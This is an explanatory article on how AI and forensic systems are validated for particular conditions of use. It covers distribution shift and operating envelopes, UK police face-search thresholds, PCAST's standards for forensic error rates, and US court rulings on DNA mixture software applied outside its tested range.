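# How to tell when an AI system is used outside the conditions its accuracy was tested on

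## What does it mean to validate an AI system for certain conditions?

Validating an AI system means showing with objective evidence that it meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and is now revising, takes this definition from an international quality standard. Testers therefore validate a system for a particular use rather than in general, and that use involves particular inputs, people, settings and a task.

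The evidence usually comes from a test in which a tester runs the system on cases whose correct answers are already known, counts the right and wrong outputs, and publishes a rate. An accuracy claim is a statement, based on a particular test, of how often a system is right or wrong. Examples are "right in 95 per cent of cases" and a false positive rate, which is the share of cases with the true answer "no" for which the system answers "yes". Many systems compute a score and compare it with a cut-off, called the decision threshold, to produce a yes or a no. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more misses.

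In UK police face searches, the vendor, deployers and user know different things about the system. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, the probe image, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The vendor is Cognitec, which sells the software. The deployers are the Home Office, which procured it, and the police forces that use it. The user is the trained operator who supplies the probe image and reviews the candidates the software returns. The vendor knows how it built the software, while the operator sees the photograph and may know nothing of the tests.

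For the test reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory ran about 3,900 searches for people who had no photograph in the reference database, so any candidate scoring above the threshold was a false positive. No search returned a false positive at a threshold of 0.90, but 2.7 per cent did at 0.80 and 32.6 per cent did at 0.70. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 also raised the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, from 91.9 to 99.8 per cent. The software's false positive rate therefore depends on the threshold, even on one set of photographs.

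### A headline accuracy is an average

Suppose we sort all the cases in a test into conditions that do not overlap, such as clear images and poor ones. The overall accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{c} \text{share}(c) \times \text{accuracy}(c)$$

where share(c) is the fraction of cases that fall under condition c. Take a system that is right on 99 per cent of clear images and 70 per cent of poor ones.

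| | Clear images | Poor images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within the condition | 99% | 70% | |
| Share in the test | 90% | 10% | 96.1% |
| Share in use | 30% | 70% | 78.7% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise 96.1 per cent accuracy, but the deployer will get 78.7 per cent. The system is the same in both rows, and only the mix of cases differs. A difference between the mix in the test data and the mix in use is called a distribution shift.

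In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the average false positive rate depended on the weight given to each group. This rate is the chance that a search for someone absent from the database returns a candidate. At the 0.70 threshold, it was 71.6 per cent for probe images of Black women and 8.4 per cent for those of white men. With equal weight on six groups by ethnicity and gender, the average was 34 per cent. The laboratory then reweighted the same results, and the average fell to 15 per cent when the mix of probe images matched the national census and to 13 per cent when it matched police arrests, most of which were of white men. All three averages are correct, but the rate for probe images of Black women is 71.6 per cent whichever weighting is used.

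In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) applies the same sum to individual inputs, for a camera system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Each possible input counts as 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, weighted by how often that input occurs. The total is the probability of failure. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so developers estimate the total from a test set, and the estimate is good only if the test set, however large it is, is representative of what the system will meet. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution would keep the estimate within 1.2 percentage points of the truth, with at most a one in a thousand chance of a larger error. If the samples all show dry, sunny taxiways, the calculation gives no assurance about performance in fog.

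A condition absent from the test has a share of zero in the formula, so its term drops out. The headline figure would be the same whether the system handled that condition perfectly or failed every time. If a system scored 99 per cent on the conditions in its test and a fifth of real cases belong to some other condition, its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 79.2 per cent (every untested case wrong) to 99.2 per cent (every one right), and the test results cannot narrow that range.

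An AI system's accuracy under tested conditions may not carry over to untested ones. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports an experiment with software that flags enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, trained separately on each of four sets of adult images. The researchers found no consistent link between age and false alarms among healthy adults, but among healthy children under 11, false alarms were more frequent the younger the child, whichever set was used for training. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial chest X-ray tool for adults, on children and found clinically acceptable performance, though it was weaker at ages 2 to 6 than at 7 to 14. Until someone tests a tool on children, its accuracy for them should be described as unknown rather than poor.

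### The operating envelope

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions (inputs, population, settings and task) under which someone has measured its accuracy and found it adequate. So although the National Physical Laboratory measured the police software at a threshold of 0.70, a deployer who cannot accept false candidates in a third of searches at that threshold should treat that setting as outside the envelope. An off-distribution input is of a kind that is rare in the test data or missing from it.

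Engineers of self-driving vehicles use a related term, the operational design domain, for the conditions in which a designer intends a system to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the domain, unlike a Chinese one, but the detector may still fail on it because only a handful of training images showed one. A designer can declare a domain without having evidence about everything in it, so the operating envelope is often smaller than the domain.

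An accuracy claim is therefore incomplete without a stated scope, and several recent works call for putting that scope in writing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which starts from automated driving, lists a mismatch between the deployment domain and the claimed scope among the ways an evaluation fails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study name the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) recommends that regulators require explicit boundaries that also cover languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. Forensic scientists have an older version of the same idea. They distinguish foundational validity (studies show that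 a method can work at a measured level of accuracy) from validity as applied (an examiner applied the method reliably in this case, and the studies are relevant to the case).

### Training data and test data

The conditions an AI system is validated for depend on its test data, the examples developers hold back to measure how well it has learned. Much of the technical literature instead sets the boundary by the training data, the examples the system learns from. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), for example, counts data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers differs from the one in training. Hodge and colleagues insist on separate training and test sets, with only the training set available while the model learns. The separation matters because a system can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones.

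An input can therefore resemble the training data and still be untested. If a developer trains a skin-lesion classifier on photographs from clinic cameras and phones but tests it only on the clinic photographs, phone photographs will resemble the training data, but nobody will have measured how often the classifier gets them right. A tool can also be tested on inputs outside its original purpose, as the adult X-ray tool was on children's X-rays.

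Testing a model on held-back data is not enough if that data comes from the same source as the training data. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a random split of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both parts, so a model that has learned the artefact passes the test. They cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection on X-rays, in which performance varied between hospitals and models could exploit clues to which hospital an image came from. Using those clues would improve a model's score on held-back images from the same hospitals.

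### Four ways of leaving the envelope

The kind or quality of the input may change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model built on coughs recorded in hospitals and then released as a phone app. People cough into their own phones' microphones, so the model receives a different sound even when the illness is the same.

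The population can also change. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review, includes a 2023 study by Hardie of two programs that look for nodules in lung scans. The program that did better in adults found 95.5 per cent of their nodules but only 53.1 per cent of children's. The other found 83.9 per cent in adults and 68.4 per cent in children, so a children's hospital that relied on the adult figures would have chosen the program that missed more nodules in children. Hardie attributed the drop to nodule size, which averaged 5.4 millimetres across in the children and 11.0 in the adults.

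A deployer can also take a system outside its validated conditions by changing a setting, even if the inputs stay the same. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs raised the match threshold after learning in September 2024 of the software's uneven error rates. They reversed the decision the following month because forces complained of too few leads. The share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent. Any false positive rate quoted for the higher threshold no longer applied after the reversal.

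The last way is a change of task. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. If the system predicts a short stay, an employer takes this as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The prediction may be accurate, but testing it did not measure diligence, and people also leave jobs because of working conditions or better offers.

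Only some of these changes can be detected from the input. Software could in principle tell a muffled recording from a clean one, and a child's age may or may not be evident from the scan. Lowering a threshold or interpreting the output differently doesn't change the input, so to detect these changes someone has to check the configuration and how people use the output.

### Why users rarely notice

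Most systems return the same kind of answer whether or not a case falls within the conditions they were validated for. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the police software with no threshold applied, every search for someone who was not in the database still produced a ranked list of candidates, all of them wrong. Such a list looks like the one an operator gets when the right person is at the top.

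In one of the laboratory's 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, the software could not process the photograph. Such a failure shows only that the software could not extract the facial features it needs. It will still process a photograph unlike any in the test if it can extract some features from it.

A low confidence score is also not a reliable warning that a system is being used outside its tested conditions. Many systems estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, but Mukundan and colleagues cite work by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) showing that these estimates can fail under distribution shift. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection are trying to develop a separate warning.

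Users do not reliably learn of their mistake from experience either. They consult these systems because they do not know the answer, so they seldom notice when an output is wrong. They also see cases one at a time, and no single image can show that poor images have risen from 10 to 70 per cent of the workload. By November 2025, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. It was not known how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match.

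## What must forensic scientists show before they quote an error rate in a case?

A forensic scientist who quotes an error rate in a criminal case should be able to show that the rate was measured in sound tests and that those tests resemble the case. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, took this position. It reviewed methods that link a trace from a crime scene to a person or object, including the comparison of DNA, fingerprints, bitemarks, bullets and shoeprints. Examiners who use these methods, like operators of a face search, can't check a result against a known answer during the case, so confidence in the result has to come from tests done elsewhere.

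### Foundational validity and validity as applied

Under PCAST's definition, a method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if an examiner gets the same result twice from the same sources, and reproducible if different examiners get the same result as each other. Accuracy is measured by the false positive rate, which is the share of pairs from different sources that the method wrongly links, and the sensitivity, which is the share of pairs from the same source that it correctly links. The study samples must be of the quality found in real cases, so a rate measured on full, clean fingerprints would not be relevant to smudged, partial ones. Several groups should reach similar results, and the people who run or oversee the studies should have no stake in the outcome.

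PCAST sets two tests for validity as applied, which means validity in a single case. First, the examiner must have shown, in trials with known answers, that they can apply the method reliably, and must actually have done so in this case. Other scientists can judge that only if they can see the procedures, results and laboratory notes. Second, the examiner should report the false positive rate and sensitivity from the studies, show that the study samples are relevant to the facts of the case, and claim no more than the evidence supports. With fingerprints, for example, a false match may be more likely when the print is poor, so the rate should come from prints "comparable in quality and completeness to the case at hand".

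The burden of proof therefore lies with the person who quotes the rate. An examiner who cannot say whether the prints in the study were as poor as the one in evidence has not met that burden, and nobody else has to prove that the prints differed.

### Black-box studies and the limits of experience

PCAST calls a method objective if its steps are specified in enough detail that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, could carry them out. Researchers can then measure the accuracy of each step. In a subjective method, such as fingerprint comparison, the examiner decides which features matter and how similar two samples must be to count as a match. Researchers cannot inspect those decisions, so they test the examiner as a "black box". They give many examiners many comparisons whose answers the researchers know, and count the mistakes. PCAST's model for such tests is an FBI study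 in which 169 fingerprint examiners worked on a pool of 744 pairs of prints.

An AI system is automated, so it counts as objective under this definition. But a black-box study is the better model for testing a neural network, because the network learns its own steps from data and nobody can check them one at a time, as a laboratory can check how it measures a DNA fragment.

Experience cannot replace a study of this kind, because examiners seldom find out when they were wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, based on the one mistake the bureau knew of among 11 million identifications. PCAST pointed out that he had assumed every mistake had come to light. For the same reason, the absence of reported wrongful arrests from UK police face searches is weak evidence that the searches are accurate.

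Accreditation, certification and written protocols do not establish a method's error rate, because a laboratory can follow its protocol perfectly and still use a method that often gives the wrong answer. Proficiency tests, in which examiners work on samples with known answers, measure how often examiners are wrong, but only for samples as hard as the ones in the test. PCAST recorded that the president of the leading US proficiency-testing company told a public meeting in 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community."

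### DNA mixtures and likelihood ratios

DNA is easiest to interpret when it comes from one person. A forensic profile records which variants, called alleles, a person has at a set of places in the genome. People inherit one allele from each parent, so one person shows at most two at each place. Three people who have touched the same steering wheel can leave up to six, or fewer where they share alleles. The laboratory's instrument shows alleles as peaks, which are generally taller when there is more DNA. The copying process that makes small samples readable also adds small false peaks, called stutter, and can miss real alleles when there is little DNA.

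The hardest person to identify in a mixture is usually a minor contributor, someone who left a small share of the DNA, because that person's peaks may be no taller than stutter. Analysts often cannot tell for certain even how many people contributed.

Examiners at first interpreted such mixtures largely by judgement. PCAST describes a 2011 experiment in which Dror and Hampikian used a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The two original experts, who knew of testimony against the suspect, had both concluded that they could not exclude him as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same DNA data to 17 other examiners without the testimony. One agreed with the original experts, and 12 excluded the suspect.

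Many laboratories have since moved to probabilistic genotyping software, which models how peaks arise and computes a likelihood ratio (LR). For a mixture of three people, this might be

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{profile} \mid \text{the suspect and two unknown people contributed})}{\Pr(\text{profile} \mid \text{three unknown people contributed})}$$

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of one million means the observed profile is a million times more probable on the first account than on the second. It does not mean the odds are a million to one that the suspect contributed, because those odds also depend on the other evidence in the case.

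A likelihood ratio is not an error rate. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), explains that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio to check a result against, because the number depends on the model, the assumptions and the laboratory's settings. Testers can still prepare mixtures from known people and count how often the ratio falls on the wrong side of 1. They can also check whether the ratios are calibrated. If they are, people who did not contribute to a mixture should get a ratio of 1,000 or more in at most one comparison in 1,000. Checking a ratio of a billion directly would take over a billion comparisons, so testers have to use statistical shortcuts for the very large ratios that juries hear.

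### Three contributors and 20 per cent

PCAST assessed DNA software for specific conditions of use. It found that published evidence supported some programs for mixtures of three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the intact DNA and the total amount of DNA exceeded the minimum the method requires. These three limits define an operating envelope, and an analyst can check a sample against them before relying on the result.

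The limits reflected the studies published at the time. For mixtures of four people, PCAST found published tests of the two most widely used programs, TrueAllele and STRmix. The TrueAllele tests covered 7 and 17 distinct mixtures, and the STRmix tests covered 2 and 3. Validating an important diagnostic test in human genetics would typically involve hundreds of samples. The programs' developers had also carried out most of the studies. A developer of STRmix told PCAST that laboratories had analysed many more mixtures without publishing the data. PCAST did not count the unpublished data and expected the limits to widen as more studies were published.

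PCAST (2017) changed the wording in an addendum the following January, applying the 20 per cent minimum to the "person of interest", usually the suspect, rather than the minor contributor. Suppose three people left 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the DNA, and the suspect, if a contributor, left the 30 per cent. The sample falls outside the first version's range because the smallest contributor is below 20 per cent, but it falls inside the second's. If the suspect would instead be the 10 per cent contributor, the sample falls outside both. PCAST also called the range approximate and accepted a suggestion that degraded DNA, very small amounts of DNA and chemicals that interfere with copying deserve attention as well as the number of contributors.

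Applying such a limit takes some judgement, because the analyst has to estimate the number of contributors from the same profile that the software will interpret. In a recent proficiency test described by Butler and colleagues, participants' estimates of the number of people in a four-person mixture ranged from three to five. An analyst who counted three would have wrongly placed the sample within PCAST's limit on contributors.

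### How similar must the test samples be?

Butler and colleagues use the term factor space for the full range of situations likely to occur in casework, described by the variables that affect how difficult a sample is. For DNA mixtures, these include the number of contributors, the share and amount of DNA from each, its condition, and how many alleles the contributors have in common. A laboratory that distinguished four numbers of contributors, five amounts of DNA, five mixing ratios, three levels of degradation and three levels of allele sharing would have 900 combinations to cover.

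Butler and colleagues treat reliability as a matter of degree. How far to trust a result depends on how many known samples of similar complexity were tested, how the system performed on them, and how closely those samples resemble the one in the case. An average over many sample types and programs does not supply this information, and Butler and colleagues reject applying such an average to a specific case. They also decline to set a general limit like PCAST's, leaving each laboratory's technical leader to decide when a casework sample lies outside the laboratory's own validation experiments. Finding out where a system performs badly helps to set these limits, because a model may not work on data unlike those in the validation set.

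Butler and colleagues also see grounds for some confidence when few or no test samples closely match the one in the case, provided the system performs well on many known samples that are harder, with more contributors, less DNA or more degradation. So a laboratory need not test samples from all 900 combinations. But good results on easier samples do not justify confidence about harder ones. As PCAST noted, an analyst who passes a test on DNA from single individuals has not shown that they can interpret complex mixtures.

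By 2024 researchers had published many more tests, and Butler and colleagues summarise 72 studies of the software. Some covered mixtures of more than three people and compared programs directly, both of which PCAST had found lacking. Greenspoon and colleagues (2024) ran STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mixtures of two, three and four people. In 79 of 152 comparisons the two likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other, and in 40 they differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Many of the gaps had little practical meaning because the ratios were too close to 1, and the researchers counted only 14 of the differences as informative. For one mixture, however, STRmix gave a ratio of about 10 million, which supports the person having contributed, while TrueAllele gave about one in 100 million, which supports the opposite. The researchers traced the gap mainly to differences in how the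 programs treat missing alleles and stutter.

Agreement was much better under narrower conditions. Riman and colleagues (2024) had three laboratories run the same program on identical files from 265 mixtures, and over 92 per cent of the ratios agreed within a factor of ten. Boodoosingh and colleagues (2024) compared eight laboratories and found essentially identical results once a contributor supplied roughly 100 to 150 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). Butler and colleagues note that the eight-laboratory study did not settle whether laboratories should restrict the software to samples with that much DNA. These studies extended the tested range but showed that results remain least stable for people who left very little DNA.

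Outsiders cannot check most laboratories' own limits. Butler and colleagues found 20 publicly accessible summaries of laboratories' internal validation. Some did not state consistently how many samples the laboratory had tested, and many showed results as graphs without the underlying ratios or the assumptions behind them. The reviewers concluded that public validation data lack the detail needed to assess reliability independently. Several laboratories invited them to examine the data privately, but the reviewers declined because, they said, this would only replace "trust the laboratory" with "trust the NIST authors". They add that even better data would not have allowed a general verdict on the accuracy of the reported ratios, because there is no true ratio to compare them with.

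### Objections to PCAST

When PCAST's report came out, US Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on which evidence courts should admit, according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016). The department also complained that PCAST had overlooked many relevant studies. PCAST then asked for them, received responses from 26 parties and considered the papers they cited, which numbered more than 400. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

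In January 2021 the Department of Justice published its full objections to the PCAST report. The statement focused on fingerprints, firearms and other evidence that examiners compare by eye, and barely discussed DNA software. The department argued that PCAST was wrong to apply the standards of measurement science to these examiners because they do not measure anything. Researchers can still count how often examiners' conclusions are wrong, even if the examiners measure nothing.

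The department also denied that validation requires one fixed set of study criteria. It said that none of PCAST's criteria was controversial on its own, but that no authority required all of them together. It added that several imperfect studies can jointly support a conclusion that none could support alone. This is reasonable if the studies have different flaws, but many firearms studies had the same one. The gun that had fired each test bullet was always among the options, so examiners could succeed by elimination. Adding more studies with this design would not have corrected the error rates. According to PCAST, such studies underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold.

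The Department of Justice's best argument about error rates in court is that rates from black-box studies "cannot be generalized to different laboratories, examiners, and casework situations". Error rates vary with the difficulty of the comparison, the examiner's skill and the laboratory's procedures, and volunteers in a study know that they are being tested. The department also noted that the studies leave out a safeguard found in casework, a second examiner who checks the first. In one fingerprint study, second examiners reviewed 15 false identifications and confirmed none of them.

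Part of this applies to AI. A fixed version of a program does not vary in skill as examiners do, but its error rate still depends on the difficulty of the input, and testing the software alone does not measure how it performs with a human reviewer. The department and the NIST reviewers largely agree that an overall error rate is little guide to a particular case. The department used this point to resist quoting study rates in casework at all, while Butler and colleagues ask for test data from samples like the one in the case. Asking for such data is better, because without any relevant rate a court has only the examiner's confidence to go on. The Innocence Project's *January 13, 2021 DOJ Statement on PCAST report* (2021), a letter from lawyers who work to overturn wrongful convictions, described the department as rejecting PCAST's scientific principles altogether.

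John Buckleton, a developer of the DNA program STRmix, agreed with PCAST that testing on different kinds of mixtures was necessary. Mark Perlin, the developer of TrueAllele, told PCAST it was unnecessary because, he said, his program's likelihood ratios could not mathematically implicate anyone wrongly. Perlin's position has a sound idea behind it. A good model should give a less conclusive ratio, nearer to 1, when the sample is poor, and studies do find this trend. PCAST was not persuaded. The calculation relies on assumptions about stutter and missing alleles, and if these are wrong for a type of sample, the ratio will be wrong too. The two programs' ratios for one mixture later differed by 15 powers of ten, so at least one of them must have been much too far from 1.

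### Using a method outside its intended scope

The Justice Department cited ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, to support flexibility, since it leaves the design of a validation study to each laboratory. The same clause, 7.2.2.1 in the 2017 edition, also specifies when validation is mandatory. A laboratory that uses a published standard method as intended only has to verify that it can perform the method. It must validate any method it developed itself, and any standard method it has modified or uses outside the intended scope, as European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods* explains.

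European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, was asked whether a laboratory could apply a standard for testing water to fuels or salted peanuts. It replied in *Standard methods used outside their intended scope* that the laboratory would have to describe the method as an in-house one "adapted from" the standard, not simply as the standard method, and validate it for the new use, because the original validation took place in very different circumstances. In an example from NIST's glossary entry *Validation*, a laboratory takes a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water and validates it for human blood serum as well.

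The standard thus allows new uses, but a laboratory cannot carry the old accuracy figure over to them. Most organisations that deploy AI are not laboratories, so the standard does not bind them. They can easily apply the same rule, though. Under it, a hospital that uses an adult X-ray tool on children would have to validate that use as a new method.

### Questions to ask about an AI output

A deployer, a regulator or a court can turn the forensic tests into questions for anyone who relies on an AI system's accuracy figure.

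| What the forensic scientist must show | Question about an AI output |
|---|---|
| Studies have measured the method's error rates | Who measured how often this version is wrong, on cases with known answers, and did they have a stake in the result? |
| The examiner is able to apply the method | Has anyone tested how well users perform with the system? |
| The examiner applied it properly in this case | Do records show the input, version, settings and threshold, and do they match the test? |
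| The study samples are relevant to the case | Did the test include enough inputs like this one, or harder ones, and how did the system do on them? |
| The claim goes no further than the evidence | Does the quoted figure describe these conditions, or an average over easier ones? |

If a UK officer searches at a threshold of 0.70 and cites the National Physical Laboratory's finding of no false positives at 0.90, the study is sound and the figure is correct, but the figure was measured at a different threshold from the one the officer used.

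The comparison with forensic science is weaker for software that changes often. A laboratory knows when it alters its own protocol, but a vendor may update a model on its own servers without the user noticing. An update is a modification by the logic of ISO/IEC 17025, so users should not quote the old error rate for the new version until someone has tested that version.

AI inputs are also harder to describe. DNA analysts know from biology which factors affect the difficulty of a mixture and, for most of them, whether an increase makes it harder or easier. No comparable list exists for photographs or free text, and a model may depend on something nobody thought to list. Some X-ray models, for example, relied on clues about which hospital an image came from. The argument from harder samples is also weaker for AI, because it requires ranking inputs by difficulty, and a small child's chest X-ray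 is not simply an easier or harder version of an adult's.

Finally, forensic scientists can make test samples with known answers by mixing DNA from known people in known proportions. PCAST estimated that a laboratory could prepare and process hundreds of such mixtures within a few weeks. An employer testing a hiring system can't do this, because nobody knows in advance how diligent an applicant will be. The employer has to wait to find out, and even then learns it only for the people who were hired.

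## How have courts treated DNA software used outside its tested range?

Some US federal judges have excluded DNA software results from samples at or beyond the limits of what a laboratory had tested. Others have admitted such results and left the defence to challenge them before the jury.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert testimony must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on enough facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and it reflects a reliable application of them to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for this screening. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control it, and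 whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Rule 702's last two requirements correspond closely to foundational validity and validity as applied. Disputes about a tested range mostly concern the last requirement, because the software may work well in general and still be unproven on the sample in the case.

### A contributor of 7 per cent

In September 2015, police in Michigan found a pistol in a locked chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house. The chest belonged to another resident, who had the only key. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so possessing the gun would have been a crime with a minimum sentence of 15 years. The state police laboratory concluded that three people had left DNA on the gun, in shares of 68, 25 and 7 per cent. The DNA software STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of Gissantaner having contributed. He matched the smallest contributor, whose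 share was about 49 picograms, the DNA of eight or nine cells.

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the trial judge excluded the STRmix result after hearing from two experts she had appointed (Neff, 2019). Both accepted STRmix in general. Michael Coble thought the laboratory had applied it properly to this sample. Dan Krane thought the share and amount of DNA in the sample were below the levels for which the laboratory had validated the program, and that nobody should assume a tool works outside its tested range.

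Neff quoted PCAST's 20 per cent limit and noted that Gissantaner's supposed share was 7 per cent. That is too low whether the limit applies to the smallest contributor or to the person of interest, since he was both. But her ruling rested mainly on the laboratory's own validation, whose written summary set no lower limit on the share or amount of DNA. When Krane raised this, prosecutors filed two tables of further tests, one of mixtures from old cases and one of mixtures made in the laboratory. The tables showed that the laboratory had run samples as small as Gissantaner's, but they left out the likelihood ratios and the false positive rates. Nobody knew for certain who had contributed DNA to the mixtures from old cases.

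In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed her decision in *United States v. Gissantaner*. Sutton (2021) wrote for the three judges that the laboratory had validated STRmix at these levels. It had tested one mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4 per cent of the DNA and another in which the smallest contributor supplied 26 picograms. The extra data included a laboratory-made mixture in which one contributor supplied 3.2 per cent of the DNA, or 32 picograms, and the FBI had tested similar samples. Sutton held that gaps in how the laboratory presented its results were for the jury to weigh. He did not discuss the 20 per cent limit. From PCAST's report, he quoted only the description of such software as "a major improvement over purely subjective interpretation".

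Sutton had a good answer to the charge that nobody had tested samples this small, but a weaker one to the question of how well STRmix did on them, because the list of test samples came without results. The best evidence for the result came from published studies. Krane himself accepted that fewer than 1 in 1,000 non-contributors in those studies received a ratio of 1,000 or more, and that many millions might have to be compared before one reached 49 million. These figures are reassuring if they also hold for contributors of 49 picograms, and the laboratory's missing results could have helped to show whether they do.

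Sutton also found it puzzling that Neff trusted STRmix's estimate that a contributor supplied 7 per cent of the DNA but doubted its likelihood ratio for that contributor. But a program can estimate shares well and still misjudge the evidence about a particular person. If the 7 per cent estimate was also unreliable, nobody could tell whether the sample fell within the tested range, which would be another reason for caution.

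### When the limit depends on an estimate

That difficulty decided *United States v. Ortiz*. The San Diego police laboratory had validated STRmix for mixtures of up to five people and treated larger ones as unsuitable for comparison. In 2020 police found a handgun in a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people. The laboratory's analyst, Adam Dutra, judged that five people had left DNA on the gun, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. Ortiz accepted that the program worked on five-person mixtures but argued that this one probably had six contributors. Judge Gonzalo Curiel excluded the result in June 2024, in an order reproduced on FindLaw.

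Analysts estimate the number of contributors by counting the genuine peaks at the place in the genome that has the most, then dividing by two. Krane, testifying for Ortiz, counted twelve peaks at several places, which would require at least six people. Dutra dismissed two of the twelve as artefacts but conceded, "I can't say for certain it's not a six-person mixture."

Curiel reviewed three tests of how often analysts get this number wrong.

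| Test | Wrong on five-person mixtures | Wrong on six-person mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 31 laboratories, published 2018 | 64% of mixtures | 100% of mixtures |
| 134 analysts, published 2023 | 95% of analysts | 100% of analysts, though some gave a range that included six |
| San Diego laboratory, 2016 | 45% of mixtures | Not tested |

The 31 laboratories undercounted the contributors in all 65 of their six-person mixtures. An analyst who relied on those counts to enforce a limit of five contributors would have accepted them all.

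These rates give the chance of miscounting a six-person mixture. To judge whether the sample in Ortiz's case had six contributors, Curiel needed the chance that a mixture counted as five really had six, which also depends on how common six-person mixtures are. He overstated what the studies showed when he said that their trend overwhelmingly suggested an undercount here.

The sample itself gave better reason to suspect an undercount. It contained 450 picograms of DNA, less than the recommended 500, and Dutra made his count from a third run, after earlier runs had used up some of the sample. Two of the people in the car were a mother and daughter, who must share at least one allele at every location tested and so produce fewer distinct peaks than two strangers might. Nobody had told Dutra about them. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), another judge had admitted a STRmix result from a laboratory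 that miscounted 55 to 65 per cent of the time. Curiel distinguished that case because little about the *Lewis* sample suggested an undercount.

Prosecutors argued that a wrong count would not matter, because it tends to make STRmix more cautious. The San Diego laboratory's tests gave this some support. When it undercounted the people in five-person mixtures, the highest ratio for someone who had not contributed was 539, far below 542 million. The FBI also found that undercounting had no effect, but it tested only three mixtures, each of three people. None of the studies had examined what a wrong count does to a six-person mixture. The San Diego laboratory's manual also ruled out six-person mixtures, which would make little sense if analysts could safely analyze them as five-person mixtures.

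Whether a sample falls within a system's tested range may depend on an estimate. That estimate can be least reliable near the limit, where it matters most, and its errors may mostly place samples within the range when they belong outside it. The person making the estimate may also want the system to produce a result. Criminal Legal News suggested that STRmix's limits might have constrained Dutra's judgement, since a count of six would have left him with nothing to report.

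A safer rule is to require that a sample fall within the tested limit for every plausible number of contributors. The sample in Ortiz's case fails this rule because six contributors were plausible as well as five. City of San Diego's *STRmix v2.6 Validation and Performance Check* (2019) describes a later version of the program that can compare two possible numbers of contributors. If a laboratory has validated the program only up to five contributors, this feature would help it choose between four and five, but not between five and six.

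Curiel was following an earlier ruling, *United States v. Williams* (2019), in which Orrick excluded a result from another DNA program, Bullet. A laboratory had validated Bullet for mixtures of two, three and four people, and Orrick excluded the result because prosecutors could not reliably show that the mixture had only four contributors. When the laboratory ran the sample as a five-person mixture, the likelihood ratio dropped substantially. In *United States v. Jazzmon Russell* (2024), a federal appeals court cited both rulings for the point that a lack of proper validation may make DNA evidence unreliable.

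### TrueAllele and the ten-contributor study

The most recent appeal ruling allowed the software's results as evidence. Pennsylvania's state police laboratory could not say with scientific certainty whether a mixture on a gun included Hunter Anderson's DNA. Police sent the data to Cybergenetics, Mark Perlin's company, whose program TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The trial judge, Brann, admitted the evidence in 2023, and Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal. In March 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision in *United States v. Anderson*, where Bove (2026) called TrueAllele "reliable enough" and said any flaws could be raised in cross-examination.

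Bove addressed the tested range in a single sentence, writing that one peer-reviewed study covered mixtures of up to ten people, which are more complex than the one on the gun. He did not state how many people had contributed to that mixture, how much DNA it contained or what share Anderson might have left, so a reader of the opinion cannot compare the sample with the study.

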